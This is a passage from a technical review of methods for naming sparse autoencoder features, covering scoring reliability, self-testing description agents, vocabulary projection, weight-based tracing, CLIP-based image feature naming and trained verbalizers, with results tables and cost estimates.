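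Scores can also vary between random draws when the description barely changes. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. For every test except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict, or less, so picking the "best-named" features from a single run is close to picking at random.

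The simulation result may not apply to the original method. The average simulation score over all the Pythia features moved from −0.12 on one draw to 0.52 on another, while average detection stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. Chance differences between individual features should nearly cancel out in an average over about 240 features, so something must have shifted the scores across whole draws. The prompt printed by van der Ben and colleagues calls for one number per text instead of one per token, so their version is a coarser test than that of Bills and colleagues.

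Small test sets probably explain part of the noise as well. Their detection test used up to ten activating and ten non-activating texts per feature. In the horse example, which also uses ten of each, the standard error of the 75% is about nine percentage points. With a hundred of each, as in Paulo and colleagues' main experiments, it would be about three.

A gap of a few points between two naming methods therefore means little if the scores come from different papers, with different texts and explainers. It means more if both methods named the same features and were tested on the same texts, and if the gap persists across several draws. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw as the check that requires the fewest resources. Passing it shows only that the scores are repeatable, because a test can make the same error every time.

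### Agents that test their own descriptions

A scorer can expose a bad description, and an agent (a language model that plans and runs its own experiments) could use the same kind of test to improve it. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system. It starts with four possible explanations of a feature's ten top-activating texts. For each explanation, a language model writes a text that should activate the feature, runs it through the studied model and checks the result. It then accepts the explanation, rejects it, revises it or tries another text. Finally, it combines the accepted explanations into one description, which can have several parts if the feature responds to several things.

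Testing a feature's description can correct mistakes in it. Neuronpedia described a feature of Qwen3-4B as responding to English contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared the two sets of descriptions, both written by GPT-5, on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy, a stricter variant of the input test, is the share of newly written sentences that bring the feature to at least half of its highest activation on the original examples. Averaged over the twelve layers, it rose from 0.30 to 0.59. Predictive accuracy, which is simulation scoring on texts the explainer had not seen, rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

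The larger gain is partly to be expected, because SAGE searches for sentences that activate the feature, and generative accuracy measures success at the same task. Generative accuracy also favours narrow descriptions, since a sentence about the most typical case is the surest way to get a strong activation. Simulation on unseen texts is the fairer comparison. The improvement there is modest but appears in eleven of the twelve layers, with a tie in the other, so it is unlikely to be luck even with only ten features per layer.

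The evidence for InterpAgent, the system by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, is weaker. It tests each description on 24 new texts, ranks competing descriptions on seven measures and revises them where they score worst. It has some convincing successes. For one feature, the original description mentioned knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and all four revisions added that the texts were in informal French. When several different descriptions do about equally well, the system flags the feature as possibly having more than one meaning.

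But a typical revision seems to be no better than the original description. With GPT-4o mini, which revised the descriptions for most of the features tested, the original ranked first more often than it would among five equally good candidates. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the original ranked first for 10 of 60 features, compared with the 12 expected if all five were equally good. The ranking also uses the same measures that guided the revisions, and at least one of them, fuzzing, looks faulty. As defined in the paper, it marks one or two random tokens in an activating text and raises the description's score when the scorer judges them responsible for the activation. Random tokens usually aren't responsible, so this measure should favor vague descriptions over precise ones.

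Neither comparison shows that the revised names are better guides to editing. SAGE tests only what activates a feature. InterpAgent can run a steering test, but by default the result doesn't count towards the ranking.

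## Can a feature be named from its weights or its effect on the output?

Researchers can also name a feature without any texts that activate it, by working out which words it makes the model more likely to write. Anyone who wants to steer a model needs to know this, because a good description of what activates a feature can be a poor guide to its effect, as with the "business competition" feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of finding these words. Vocabulary projection uses only the model's weights, while TokenChange runs the model with the feature amplified.

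### Vocabulary projection

After its last layer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more likely the token is to come next. The model gets the logits by normalising its final activation and multiplying the result by its output matrix W_U, which has one row per token. Vocabulary projection puts a feature's decoder direction v_f through the same two steps:

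w = W_U LayerNorm(v_f)

The highest entries in w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes, and the lowest to those it suppresses.

In the toy SAE from the first section, feature 4 has the decoder direction (1, 1, 0). LayerNorm is the model's own normalisation step. In Gemma and Llama models, it divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is 0.82 here, and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. With all the learned weights set to 1, the result is (1.22, 1.22, 0). A made-up vocabulary of five tokens then gets these scores:

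| Token | Row of W_U | Score |
|---|---|---|
| bridge | (2, 1, 0) | 3.7 |
| river | (1, 1, −1) | 2.4 |
| the | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| recipe | (−1, 0, 1) | −1.2 |
| clause | (−1, −1, 2) | −2.4 |

The score for "bridge" is 2 × 1.22 + 1 × 1.22, or about 3.7. An explainer given a list with "bridge" and "river" at the top would probably name the feature "bridges". With real models, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and asked it for a sentence describing what they had in common.

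Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary takes little compute. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and activations of 2,304 numbers, so projecting one feature takes about 1.2 billion FLOPs, roughly a quarter of what the model uses to process a single token of text.

Vocabulary projection saves compute by treating the feature as if it wrote directly to the output. But every later layer can transform or cancel what the feature adds, so the approximation should be worst for features in early layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did find that names from vocabulary projection passed their output test more often in deeper layers.

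Vocabulary projection can also only describe a feature using single tokens. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge might promote "Golden" and "Bridge", and the explainer would have to guess the landmark. A feature that tracks a word's position in the text or its grammatical role may not promote any recognisable set of words.

### TokenChange

TokenChange accounts for the later layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each and recorded the logits at every position. They then ran the same prompts with the feature clamped to a high value and averaged each token's change in logit over all positions. For example, if the logit for "bridge" rose from 1 to 3 at one position and from 2.5 to 5.5 at another, its average change would be 2.5. They ranked the tokens by average change and gave the explainer the 20 at each end.

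This takes two passes over the prompts, one with the feature amplified and one without. The pass without amplification is the same for every feature, so it only has to be run once for a whole dictionary. Because the method measures the effect of amplifying the feature, it is closer to a steering experiment than vocabulary projection is. But like the output test, it can miss an effect that appears only in certain contexts, because few of the random prompts will include those contexts.

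### How good are the names?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 4,160 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama. They checked the names with their input test, which uses sentences written from the name, and their output test, which uses text generated under steering.

Vocabulary projection and TokenChange did well on Gemma SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running activation that every layer reads and adds to. Names from vocabulary projection passed the output test for 56.5% of these features and names from TokenChange for 54.9%, compared with 49.2% for names from top-activating examples. On the input test, an explainer given both token lists scored 53.1%, only 3.5 points behind one given the examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude from results like these that the two methods can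 often replace the search for examples.

However, the 3.5-point gap is a favourable case. The next table gives their pass rates, in percent, for three other groups of SAEs, two of them from MLP layers, the parts of a model that process each token separately.

| SAE features | Evidence given to the explainer | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | Examples | 56.4 | 49.6 |
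| | Both token lists | 22.6 | 50.7 |
| | All three | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| GPT-2 small, residual | Examples | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| | Both token lists | 29.2 | 44.2 |
| | All three | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | Examples | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| | Both token lists | 7.1 | 40.9 |
| | All three | 50.2 | 37.1 |

Here the token lists score 15 to 34 points lower than the examples on the input test. On the output test, they clearly outperform the examples only for the GPT-2 MLP features, where the examples do no better than guessing. The other two differences are well within the margins of error of two to three points.

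The pass rate can be as low as 7% because the test compares the feature's average activation on two sets of sentences. If none of the ten sentences activates the feature, both averages are zero and the name fails. The sentences written from the token lists evidently almost never activated these features. This matters a lot for monitoring when a concept comes up, but much less for steering alone.

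Giving the explainer all the evidence at once improved the input score by 6 to 16 points over examples alone, so knowing what a feature promotes helps to explain what activates it. This approach still requires finding examples, but it is worthwhile for anyone using an SAE on Neuronpedia, where the examples are already available and adding the token lists takes little extra work.

How the evidence is combined into a final description also makes a large difference. For the Llama MLP features, concatenating three separately written descriptions scored 39.1% on the input test, compared with 62.7% when one explainer saw all the evidence. The concatenated version did better on the output test, 55.5% against 51.6%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that their methods are sensitive to the explainer's prompt, although the alternative prompts they tried for vocabulary projection brought no significant improvement.

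The prompt for vocabulary projection lists the tokens a feature promotes together with those it suppresses, without marking which are which. A feature that suppresses talk of war could therefore be named "war", and a user who amplified it to steer the model toward that topic would get less talk of war. The output test may not catch the mistake, because half of its steered texts come from pushing the feature in the negative direction. Labelling the promoted and suppressed tokens in the prompt would be an easy fix.

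### Two names for the same feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared two names by hand for each of 100 Gemma features, half from the residual stream and half from MLP layers. One name came from top-activating examples and the other from vocabulary projection. They sorted the pairs into four groups.

| Relation between the names | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Composition: each describes a different aspect of the feature | 23% |
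| Abstraction: the projection gives a broader concept | 23% |
| Different: no clear relation | 13% |

One of the composition cases activates on references to political events and milestones, but the tokens it promotes are about days, weeks and weekends. Both descriptions are accurate, and together they suggest that the feature predicts a date or period after an event is mentioned. Steering with it would probably produce text about dates and periods of time rather than politics.

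The comparison covers only names that had passed both tests, so the share of unrelated pairs is probably higher among features in general. The explainer may also cause some of the disagreement by naming a theme that isn't in the list it was given. This may be why, for one feature in the last group, vocabulary projection produced a name about self-reflection, purpose and identity in literature or philosophy, while TokenChange produced a much plainer one centred on the word "general".

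### Reviving dead features

A dead feature has no activating examples to name it from, but its decoder direction can still be projected onto the vocabulary. According to Neuronpedia, up to 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs are dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 dead features from Gemma 2 2B with text based on the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses. For each feature, a language model wrote 150 sentences from descriptions of the feature, and a program made another 1,450 prompts by combining the tokens at random.

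Among the residual-stream features, 62% (491) activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9.1% (85) of the MLP features. One revived feature promoted tokens about games and players, and a line about player agency and branching narratives activated it. Amplifying it made the model write about game balance and looking for friends to play with.

The names may explain fewer of the revivals than these figures suggest. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt that worked was only the start-of-text marker followed by a single token. Sentences written by the language model worked in only 12%. Neuronpedia's passages are 128 tokens long, so a given word rarely comes right after the marker. Some of these features may respond to that unusual position as much as to the word. Because each feature got 1,600 attempts, we would need a comparison with unrelated tokens to tell how much the projection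 helped.

Even so, the result is useful for editing. Many features that a text search would discard have a recognisable effect on the output, and one matrix product is enough to identify it.

### How many features stand for tokens?

Vocabulary projection always returns a ranked list of tokens, even for a feature that has nothing to do with any particular word. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured how many features have a list that makes sense. They checked whether each feature's ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, the vectors the model uses to represent tokens. They also used entropy to measure whether the scores of the top 100 tokens were concentrated on a few of them. These measures don't require a text collection or an explainer.

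On average across layers, 24.0% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three checks. One such feature's top tokens were variants of "freezer", "ice" and "cold", and another's were words for "your" in several languages. A third consistently promoted "ex", "Ex", "EX" and other tokens with similar beginnings, a pattern that hardly counts as a concept.

The figure of about a quarter depends on the cut-offs Liu and Deng chose. They set each one at the median score in a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each check by definition. One in eight would pass all three if the measures were unrelated, and half would pass if the measures always agreed. The pattern across layers stayed much the same when they moved the cut-offs, which supports comparisons between layers but not any particular percentage.

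There is better evidence that the checks identify a real group. Llama 3 70B judged 1,000 passing and 1,000 failing features per layer, in eight layers of each model, without being told which had passed. Cohen's kappa between its verdicts and the checks averaged 0.83, which, with groups of equal size, means they agreed on roughly nine features in ten.

Liu and Deng then ablated passing features on the prompts that activated them most, and measured how far the logit of each feature's top token moved. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for failing features with decoder directions of the same length. The later layers had therefore not cancelled the predicted effect. This check needs activating texts, which finding the names does not.

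The share of passing features in Gemma is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features pass in the early layers, but more than half pass in the last one.

Besides projecting decoder directions onto the output matrix, Liu and Deng compared each feature's encoder weights with the model's input embeddings to see which tokens in a text would activate it. By this measure, a very large share of Llama's early features are tied to input tokens, but hardly any features are after the first third of the model. Gemma uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output, so the two projections give similar results. Some of Gemma's early features may therefore pass the output test because they respond to the current word, in which case "a quarter of features predict output tokens" would be an overstatement.

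Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried the encoder and the input embeddings, but chose the decoder and output matrix because names from that pairing scored higher. The choice makes sense for steering, but it misses most of what can be read from the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In the model's middle layers, around layer 11, fewer than 1% of features pass with either projection.

### Tracing tokens through earlier layers

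A feature in a middle layer may depend on particular words indirectly, through other features that take input directly from the words' embeddings. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses these connections between features in a method called WeightLens. The method works on transcoders, which, unlike SAEs, predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

WeightLens goes through the model from the first layer to the last. For each feature, it compares the encoder weights with the input embeddings and keeps only tokens whose scores are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma and Llama. It then multiplies the encoder weights by the decoder directions of all features in earlier layers. When a product is unusually large, the earlier feature strongly activates the later one, so the earlier feature's tokens become candidates for the later one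 too. For example, if a feature in layer 2 responds to "horse" and strongly activates a feature in layer 5, "horse" becomes a candidate for the layer 5 feature.

Finally, the model processes each candidate token on its own, and WeightLens drops any token that does not activate the feature. A standard language tool merges forms such as "horse" and "horses", and the remaining words are the description. The method needs no explainer or text collection. The description can also include tokens that the feature promotes, but WeightLens has no equivalent check for them.

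The check is worth adding because a large product of weights may have no effect in practice. It could also take very little compute. Running each of Gemma's 256,000 tokens through the model once would show which features each token activates by itself, and would use about a fortieth of the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used for their search.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues obtained validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. On about 250 features per layer, these descriptions matched or beat descriptions based on activating examples on clarity and responsiveness, two of the *FADE* measures. They did worse on purity, which suggests that many of the features also activate in contexts that a list of words doesn't capture. Having GPT-4o mini rewrite the lists made little difference.

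WeightLens doesn't transfer directly to SAEs because it relies on how transcoders separate the contribution of the weights from that of the input. Features that write to an MLP layer's output also have weak individual effects. Faithfulness, the *FADE* measure of a feature's influence on the output, was low for every naming method in the comparison. WeightLens is therefore more convincing for finding what activates a feature than for guiding steering.

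### What about the other three quarters?

Some features that fail Liu and Deng's checks may still have a clear meaning. For example, a feature that promotes "horse", "pony" and "stallion" could fail because the words are spelled so differently. But if the judge was right, such features make up at most about 17% of the failing group. That figure assumes that every disagreement between the judge and the checks was over a failing feature with a sensible token list.

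Other features may matter mainly for how the model moves information between tokens. Attention heads do this by computing a query and a key for every token. A token takes in the most information from earlier tokens whose keys match its query. Liu and Deng multiplied the decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices to predict which features would attend to which. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its predicted attention went to ten other features. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of its ten strongest queries.

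Every layer had both query specialists and key hubs. In the median case, ablating a query specialist changed the attention it was supposed to affect 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating a comparable feature did, depending on the layer and model. For key hubs, the ratio was 9 to 37. In Gemma, features that failed the token checks tended to have stronger attention scores than those that passed, although the two groups overlapped a lot.

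This identifies a role for many of the unnamed features, but knowing that a feature attracts attention from ten others doesn't tell us what concept it represents, especially if those ten are also unnamed. The calculation also simplifies how attention works, because a real head distributes attention over positions in a text, each with many active features, rather than over all the features in a dictionary.

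Context explains some of the other remaining cases. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a Gemma feature in layer 12 whose activating words have no obvious theme. Each word refers to something already mentioned, with help from nearby words such as "this" or "former". A list of tokens could not express this pattern. The team found it with a second method, CircuitLens, which traces each activation back through the attention heads to the words that contributed to it. The method then hides the other words, groups similar cases and has an explainer describe each group. CircuitLens still requires activating examples, which the team took from 24 million tokens of text.

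Neuronpedia's descriptions, which come from top-activating texts, also scored worse on the features for which WeightLens found no valid token. Features that are hard to name from weights seem to be harder to name in general, so a user who turns to top-activating texts for these features can expect poorer results than that method's average score suggests.

### Naming image features with text

An image model may have no vocabulary to project onto, but a model called CLIP offers a substitute. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE on CLIP's image vectors, which puts the decoder directions in the same space as the text vectors. They computed the text vectors of the 20,000 most frequent English words and gave each feature the word closest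 to its decoder direction:

name of feature i = the word v with the highest cos(d_i, T(v))

Here T(v) is the text vector for v, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The word vectors have to be computed only once, and naming a feature requires no pictures.

The cosine also gives some indication of whether to trust the name. Rao and colleagues showed people the pictures that most activated features with high, intermediate and low cosines. The lower the cosine, the less the pictures had in common. Names were generally accurate where the pictures were consistent, with some exceptions that the researchers attributed partly to the word list.

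A missing word can lead to a misleading name, because the method always returns the nearest word in its list. Two features were both named "bridge", and adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list separated them. When Rao and colleagues instead removed "bridge", the names changed to "Prague" and "Lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of those types. Removing "tree" changed the names of two "tree" features to "ornaments" and "branches", and the first feature turned out to be about Christmas trees.

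These names were good enough to improve a classifier. Rao and colleagues trained the classifier to distinguish land birds from water birds, using pictures that showed every bird against its usual background, and limited it to five features per class. On test pictures with the backgrounds swapped, it recognised 71.3% of the land birds and 57.5% of the water birds. Keeping only the features with bird-related names raised these figures to 86.6% and 71.3%, while removing those features instead lowered both below 29%. Keeping or removing features by name therefore worked here, but choosing between two classes is much simpler than editing a generated picture.

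In *TEVI*, Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026) choose the concepts before training, set the decoder directions equal to the concepts' text vectors and train only the encoder, so every feature has a name from the start. They tested this on pictures of digits with 26 possible attribute values, such as colours and stroke thicknesses. Switching off the three features for thickness made that attribute almost impossible to recover from the edited vector, while the other attributes remained about as easy to recover as before. The approach requires a complete list of concepts in advance, which is realistic for coloured digits but not for photographs.

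For photographs, Mahajan and colleagues went back to an ordinary SAE and trained a small network to choose which features to keep, given a caption. They checked its choices against the similarity between the caption and each feature's decoder direction, a stand-in for whether the caption mentions the feature's concept. This similarity had a correlation above 0.1 with the network's choices for only 20% of the active features, compared with none when they shuffled the captions. The link is real but weak, and the result can't show whether the weakness comes from the network or the stand-in. Even so, switching off the 32 features with the strongest correlations reduced the share of pictures matched to the right caption from 24.2% to 5.2%, while switching off the bottom 32 left it at 21.0%.

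Naming features by comparing them with text vectors works only if the SAE's decoder directions lie in a space that images and text share. The inner layers of an image generator such as SDXL-Turbo have no such space, so comparing their features with CLIP's word vectors would be meaningless unless a translation between the two were learned first.

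## Can a language model describe a feature directly from its direction?

A language model can sometimes describe a feature without seeing any text that activates it. Its later layers turn activations into words, so researchers insert the feature's decoder direction into the activations of a prompt and ask the model what the direction means. The answer is a phrase or sentence, whereas vocabulary projection gives only a list of tokens. Models that haven't been trained for this task are unreliable at it, and training them requires features that someone has already named.

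### Asking an untrained model

The general technique comes from *Patchscopes* (2024), in which Ghandeharioun and colleagues insert an activation from one run of a model into another run, at a chosen layer and position. In *Self-explaining SAE features* (2024), Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues applied it to SAEs. They asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the activation at "X" with a feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a scale. The model then defined the feature as if it were a word.

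The model's explanation depends heavily on the scale. If the scale is too low, the model gives contradictory definitions, and if it is too high, the model gives generic ones, such as a word or phrase that refers to something specific. The best scale also differs between features, so Kharlapenko and colleagues generated 32 explanations per feature at scales from 0 to 200. They ranked these by how much of the feature's direction was still present at the end of the prompt in a later layer, and by how certain the model was about the first word of its answer.

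Llama 70B judged that the explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's description for about 51% of the features, or 54% when given only the three highest-ranked explanations. The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. On a strict reading, only Neuronpedia was right in 21 cases, only the new method in 20, and both in 39. On a more forgiving reading, Neuronpedia alone was right in 9 cases and the new method alone in 33. The counts differ because the new method tends to give the meaning of a word rather than the word, such as describing what compiling is for a feature that activates on "compile". Neuronpedia's descriptions were also a weak baseline, since GPT-3.5 had written them from only a few examples.

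Features that track spelling are harder to describe. For one that activates on words starting with "Char", the model wrote about gifts (as in "charity") or something charming. When asked to repeat "X" four times instead of defining it, the model sometimes produced the token.

Wrong answers are hard to spot because they are as fluent as right ones. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Llama feature for code that handles events, such as mouse clicks. At three scales, the untrained model described it as a small hill, an alarm and a formal meeting.

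### How SAEVerbalizer trains the model

Meng and colleagues train a Gemma 3 model to do this task and call the result a verbalizer. Its prompt announces an intervention in the model's hidden states and asks it to complete the sentence "The target concept is:". At one layer, the feature's direction is added to the activations h of the last four tokens before the answer:

h′ = h + α n̄ v̂

Here v̂ is the decoder direction rescaled to length 1, n̄ is the average length of the four activations, and α is a fixed strength, normally 0.2. If the four activations have lengths 90, 100, 100 and 110, then n̄ is 100 and each receives a vector of length 20. The injected vector's length is therefore proportional to the average activation length, which removes the need to search for a scale for each feature.

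The layers up to the injection point stay frozen because they produce the activations in which the SAE found its directions, and changing them could change what a direction means. The later layers learn to write the reference description. In the main version, the injection point is about a quarter of the way through a 27-billion-parameter model, so training changes most of the layers.

The reference descriptions come from Neuronpedia, and most were unsuitable. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from layer 31 of the 27B model and found no coherent pattern in the top-activating texts of 155. Neuronpedia's description was accurate for 23 of the other 45, which left 11.5% of the sample usable. They therefore had a language model rate each feature's examples and description in two rounds. They kept a feature for training only if its examples scored at least 4 out of 5 for consistency,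 its description scored at least 4 out of 5 for specificity, and the description matched at least seven of eight examples. This gave between 12,000 and 48,000 training pairs, depending on the SAE.

### How often do the descriptions match?

A second language model compared each new description with the reference. It counted the two as agreeing if they meant the same thing, overlapped strongly or were directly associated, or if one was a broader version of the other, so "animals" would match "horses".

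The table shows the percentage of descriptions that agreed, with 12,000 training pairs for every model. The global set is a random sample of 1,000 features that met the training standard. The low-index set has 200 features that met a stricter standard and come from the start of the dictionary, which Gemma Scope 2's training method prioritises.

| Model | Layer | Global set | Low-index set |
|---|---|---|---|
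| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 19.6 | 33.0 |
| | 13 | 18.7 | 27.0 |
| | 17 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| | 22 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 32.9 | 51.5 |
| | 17 | 29.4 | 44.5 |
| | 22 | 21.9 | 27.5 |
| | 29 | 11.2 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | 48.1 | 80.5 |
| | 31 | 39.4 | 62.0 |
| | 40 | 40.3 | 55.5 |
| | 53 | 24.5 | 46.0 |

With 48,000 pairs, the 27B model at layer 16 reached 52.3% on the global set and stayed at 80.5% on the low-index set. The same amount of training barely helped the 1B model at layer 22, which reached 5.5% and 10.0%.

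Larger models did better, and agreement was usually lower at later layers. One likely reason is that injecting a direction at a later layer leaves fewer layers to turn it into words. The SAEs also differ between layers, so some layers may have features that are harder to describe.

Most of the improvement came from the first 1,500 training pairs, which raised the 27B model's score on the global set at layer 16 from 1.6% untrained to 36.4%. Using 32 times as many pairs added another 16 points. The 1.6% understates what an untrained model can do, however, because the model had one attempt, with a prompt and injection point chosen for the trained version. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave their untrained model 32 attempts.

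Small changes to the prompt made little difference, and neither did varying the strength between 0.1 and 1.0. But Meng and colleagues retrained the verbalizer for each variant, so this doesn't show that a trained verbalizer works at a strength it wasn't trained on. They also trained each version only once, which makes differences of two or three points hard to interpret.

### New dictionaries and other models

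A verbalizer can describe features from an SAE it was not trained on if both SAEs use the same layer of the same model. When Meng and colleagues tested theirs on another dictionary, with about 65,000 features, agreement was 64.4% on the global set and 56.5% on the low-index set. The 56.5% result suggests that the earlier 80.5% depends partly on the dictionary used to obtain it.

Features from a different model first need translating, because its activations have a different length and arrangement. Meng and colleagues ran the same text through two models and trained an adapter, A(x) = Wx + b, to predict the second model's activation from the first's. To translate a decoder direction v, they ask how much adding v to an activation h would change the adapter's output:

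A(h + v) − A(h) = W(h + v) + b − Wh − b = Wv

The bias b cancels because it is the same with and without v. Similarly, 10 °C is 50 °F, but a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 18 °F because the 32 added to both temperatures cancels.

| Source of the features | Method | Global set | Low-index set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 7 | Own verbalizer | 17.6 | 35.5 |
| | Adapter and 27B verbalizer | 18.2 | 39.0 |
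| 4B, layer 9 | Own verbalizer | 37.6 | 56.0 |
| | Adapter and 27B verbalizer | 32.8 | 49.0 |

For the 1B model, the adapter did about as well as a verbalizer trained on 24,000 of that model's own features. The low-index figures slightly overstate how well the adapters work, because Meng and colleagues used that set to choose which version of each adapter to keep. Training an adapter requires no named features from the new model, but it does require running that model on up to 41 million tokens of text, four times as many as Paulo and colleagues used to search for activating examples.

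*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also found that the match between the describing model and the model being described matters. The researchers trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B and scored the descriptions by simulation. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 45.1 out of 100, and Qwen3 8B scored 40.6. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 39.5 when its translation layer started from random values, but 45.2 when the researchers first trained that layer to align the two Llama models' activations.

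### Combined and reversed directions

Meng and colleagues also injected two directions at once, each at half strength. Features for rivers and overflowing gave "river overflow", and features for love and coffee gave "love of coffee". This might help with concepts that have no feature of their own, such as the New York City example from the first section. However, the researchers show only selected cases and report no success rate.

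Reversing a direction didn't produce a description of the opposite concept. Two features described as "lessons learned" and "lessons" had nearly perpendicular directions, but both were described as "lesson plan" when reversed. The two signs of an SAE feature don't normally represent opposite concepts, so there was no particular reason to expect an opposite. The examples suggest that the verbalizer has learned more than a fixed label for each feature, but they are too few to show what a reversed direction means.

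### Is a matching description correct?

Agreement with a reference shows that the verbalizer can reproduce what the standard method would have written, including its mistakes. Chance matches are probably rare, since the weakest trained verbalizer agreed with the reference only about 4% of the time. But a description that is much too broad can still count as a match.

The test sets also contain only features with a clear pattern and a description that passed the filter. Nearly nine in ten features in the hand-checked sample lacked one or both. The verbalizer will write plausible descriptions for those features too, and the agreement rates don't measure how reliable those descriptions are.

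However, some mismatches occur because the reference description is faulty. Neuronpedia described one feature as being about lasting, enduring or eternal states, while the verbalizer wrote "forever", the word on which the feature was most active in every example. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that their judge had given the lowest score and attributed only 27 of the low scores to the trained model. Most of the rest came from faulty references, inconsistent judging or rarely active features.

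A trained model can write better descriptions than the ones it learned from, because errors in individual descriptions partly cancel out over thousands of examples. Pepper and colleagues showed this by measuring how often texts written from a description activated the feature. They kept Llama 3.3 70B frozen and trained only an adapter that rescales the direction and adds a bias. The bias matters because the result replaces a token's embedding in the prompt instead of being added to an existing activation. In a similar test on an 8B model, the bias accounted for about 85% of the improvement in training performance, apparently by specifying what kind of answer to give.

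With this adapter, 66.8% of the texts activated the feature, compared with 50.0% for the original descriptions and 48.1% for the untrained method. The original descriptions plus five paraphrases reached 60.4%, which is the fairest comparison because the adapter also had six different attempts. On the 8B model, the best adapter only tied with the original descriptions on detection scoring.

*SAEExplainer* uses the feature's real activations in training as well as testing. Its model first learns from Neuronpedia descriptions, then writes several candidate descriptions for each new feature. Another language model writes texts from each candidate, and the candidate whose texts activate the feature most becomes the preferred answer in the next round of training. The table shows the pass rates, in percent, of the final descriptions and of those GPT-5 wrote from activating texts, for the two layers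 tested in each model.

| Model | Input test, *SAEExplainer* | Input test, GPT-5 | Output test, *SAEExplainer* | Output test, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3 / 84.3 | 77.0 / 86.3 | 71.0 / 72.3 | 63.3 / 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0 / 77.7 | 63.3 / 77.3 | 76.0 / 77.0 | 70.0 / 75.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82.7 / 51.0 | 72.7 / 46.7 | 67.7 / 38.3 | 62.0 / 40.0 |

The input test resembles the training objective, so success on it is less surprising. The output test is more informative because training didn't reward describing the feature's effect on the model's text. *SAEExplainer* beat GPT-5 on the output test in five of the six layers, which makes descriptions from directions promising for steering. In the remaining layer, both scored close to the 33% expected from guessing.

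### When does training a verbalizer pay?

A trained verbalizer needs roughly a fiftieth of the computation per feature that the standard method does, after accounting for the sizes of the two models. It reads a prompt of about 50 tokens and writes at most 15, whereas the explainer used by Paulo and colleagues reads at least 1,280 tokens of examples.

But its training descriptions come from the standard method, so the saving applies only to features it names after training. At layer 16 of the 27B model, the training and test sets contain 50,200 features, so at least that many of the 262,144 (19%) passed the filter. Each training pair therefore requires describing about five features. Training on 48,000 pairs took about two hours on four A100 GPUs.

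The estimates below use the standard price of $0.0002 per description. They assume that filtering a feature costs as much as describing it, that a GPU costs $2 an hour, and that training time is proportional to the number of pairs. The last column is the total cost divided by $0.0002, and it excludes the small cost of running the verbalizer.

| Training pairs | Agreement on global set | Features described first | Total cost | Further features needed to break even |
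|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 7,800 | $3.60 | 18,000 |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 63,000 | $29 | 145,000 |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 251,000 | $116 | 580,000 |

With 12,000 pairs, the verbalizer saves as much work as it took to build before it has described the rest of the dictionary. With 48,000, preparing the training data uses almost the whole dictionary, and the savings match the work of building the verbalizer only during the third new dictionary of the same size. At layer 31, where only 11.5% of the features in the hand check were usable, each pair would require almost nine descriptions instead of five.

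A more expensive explainer changes the result. EleutherAI estimated that naming 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $8,500, or about $0.0057 each. At that price, filtering and training add little to the total cost, and a verbalizer trained on 48,000 pairs would break even after naming about 262,000 more features, the equivalent of one more dictionary.

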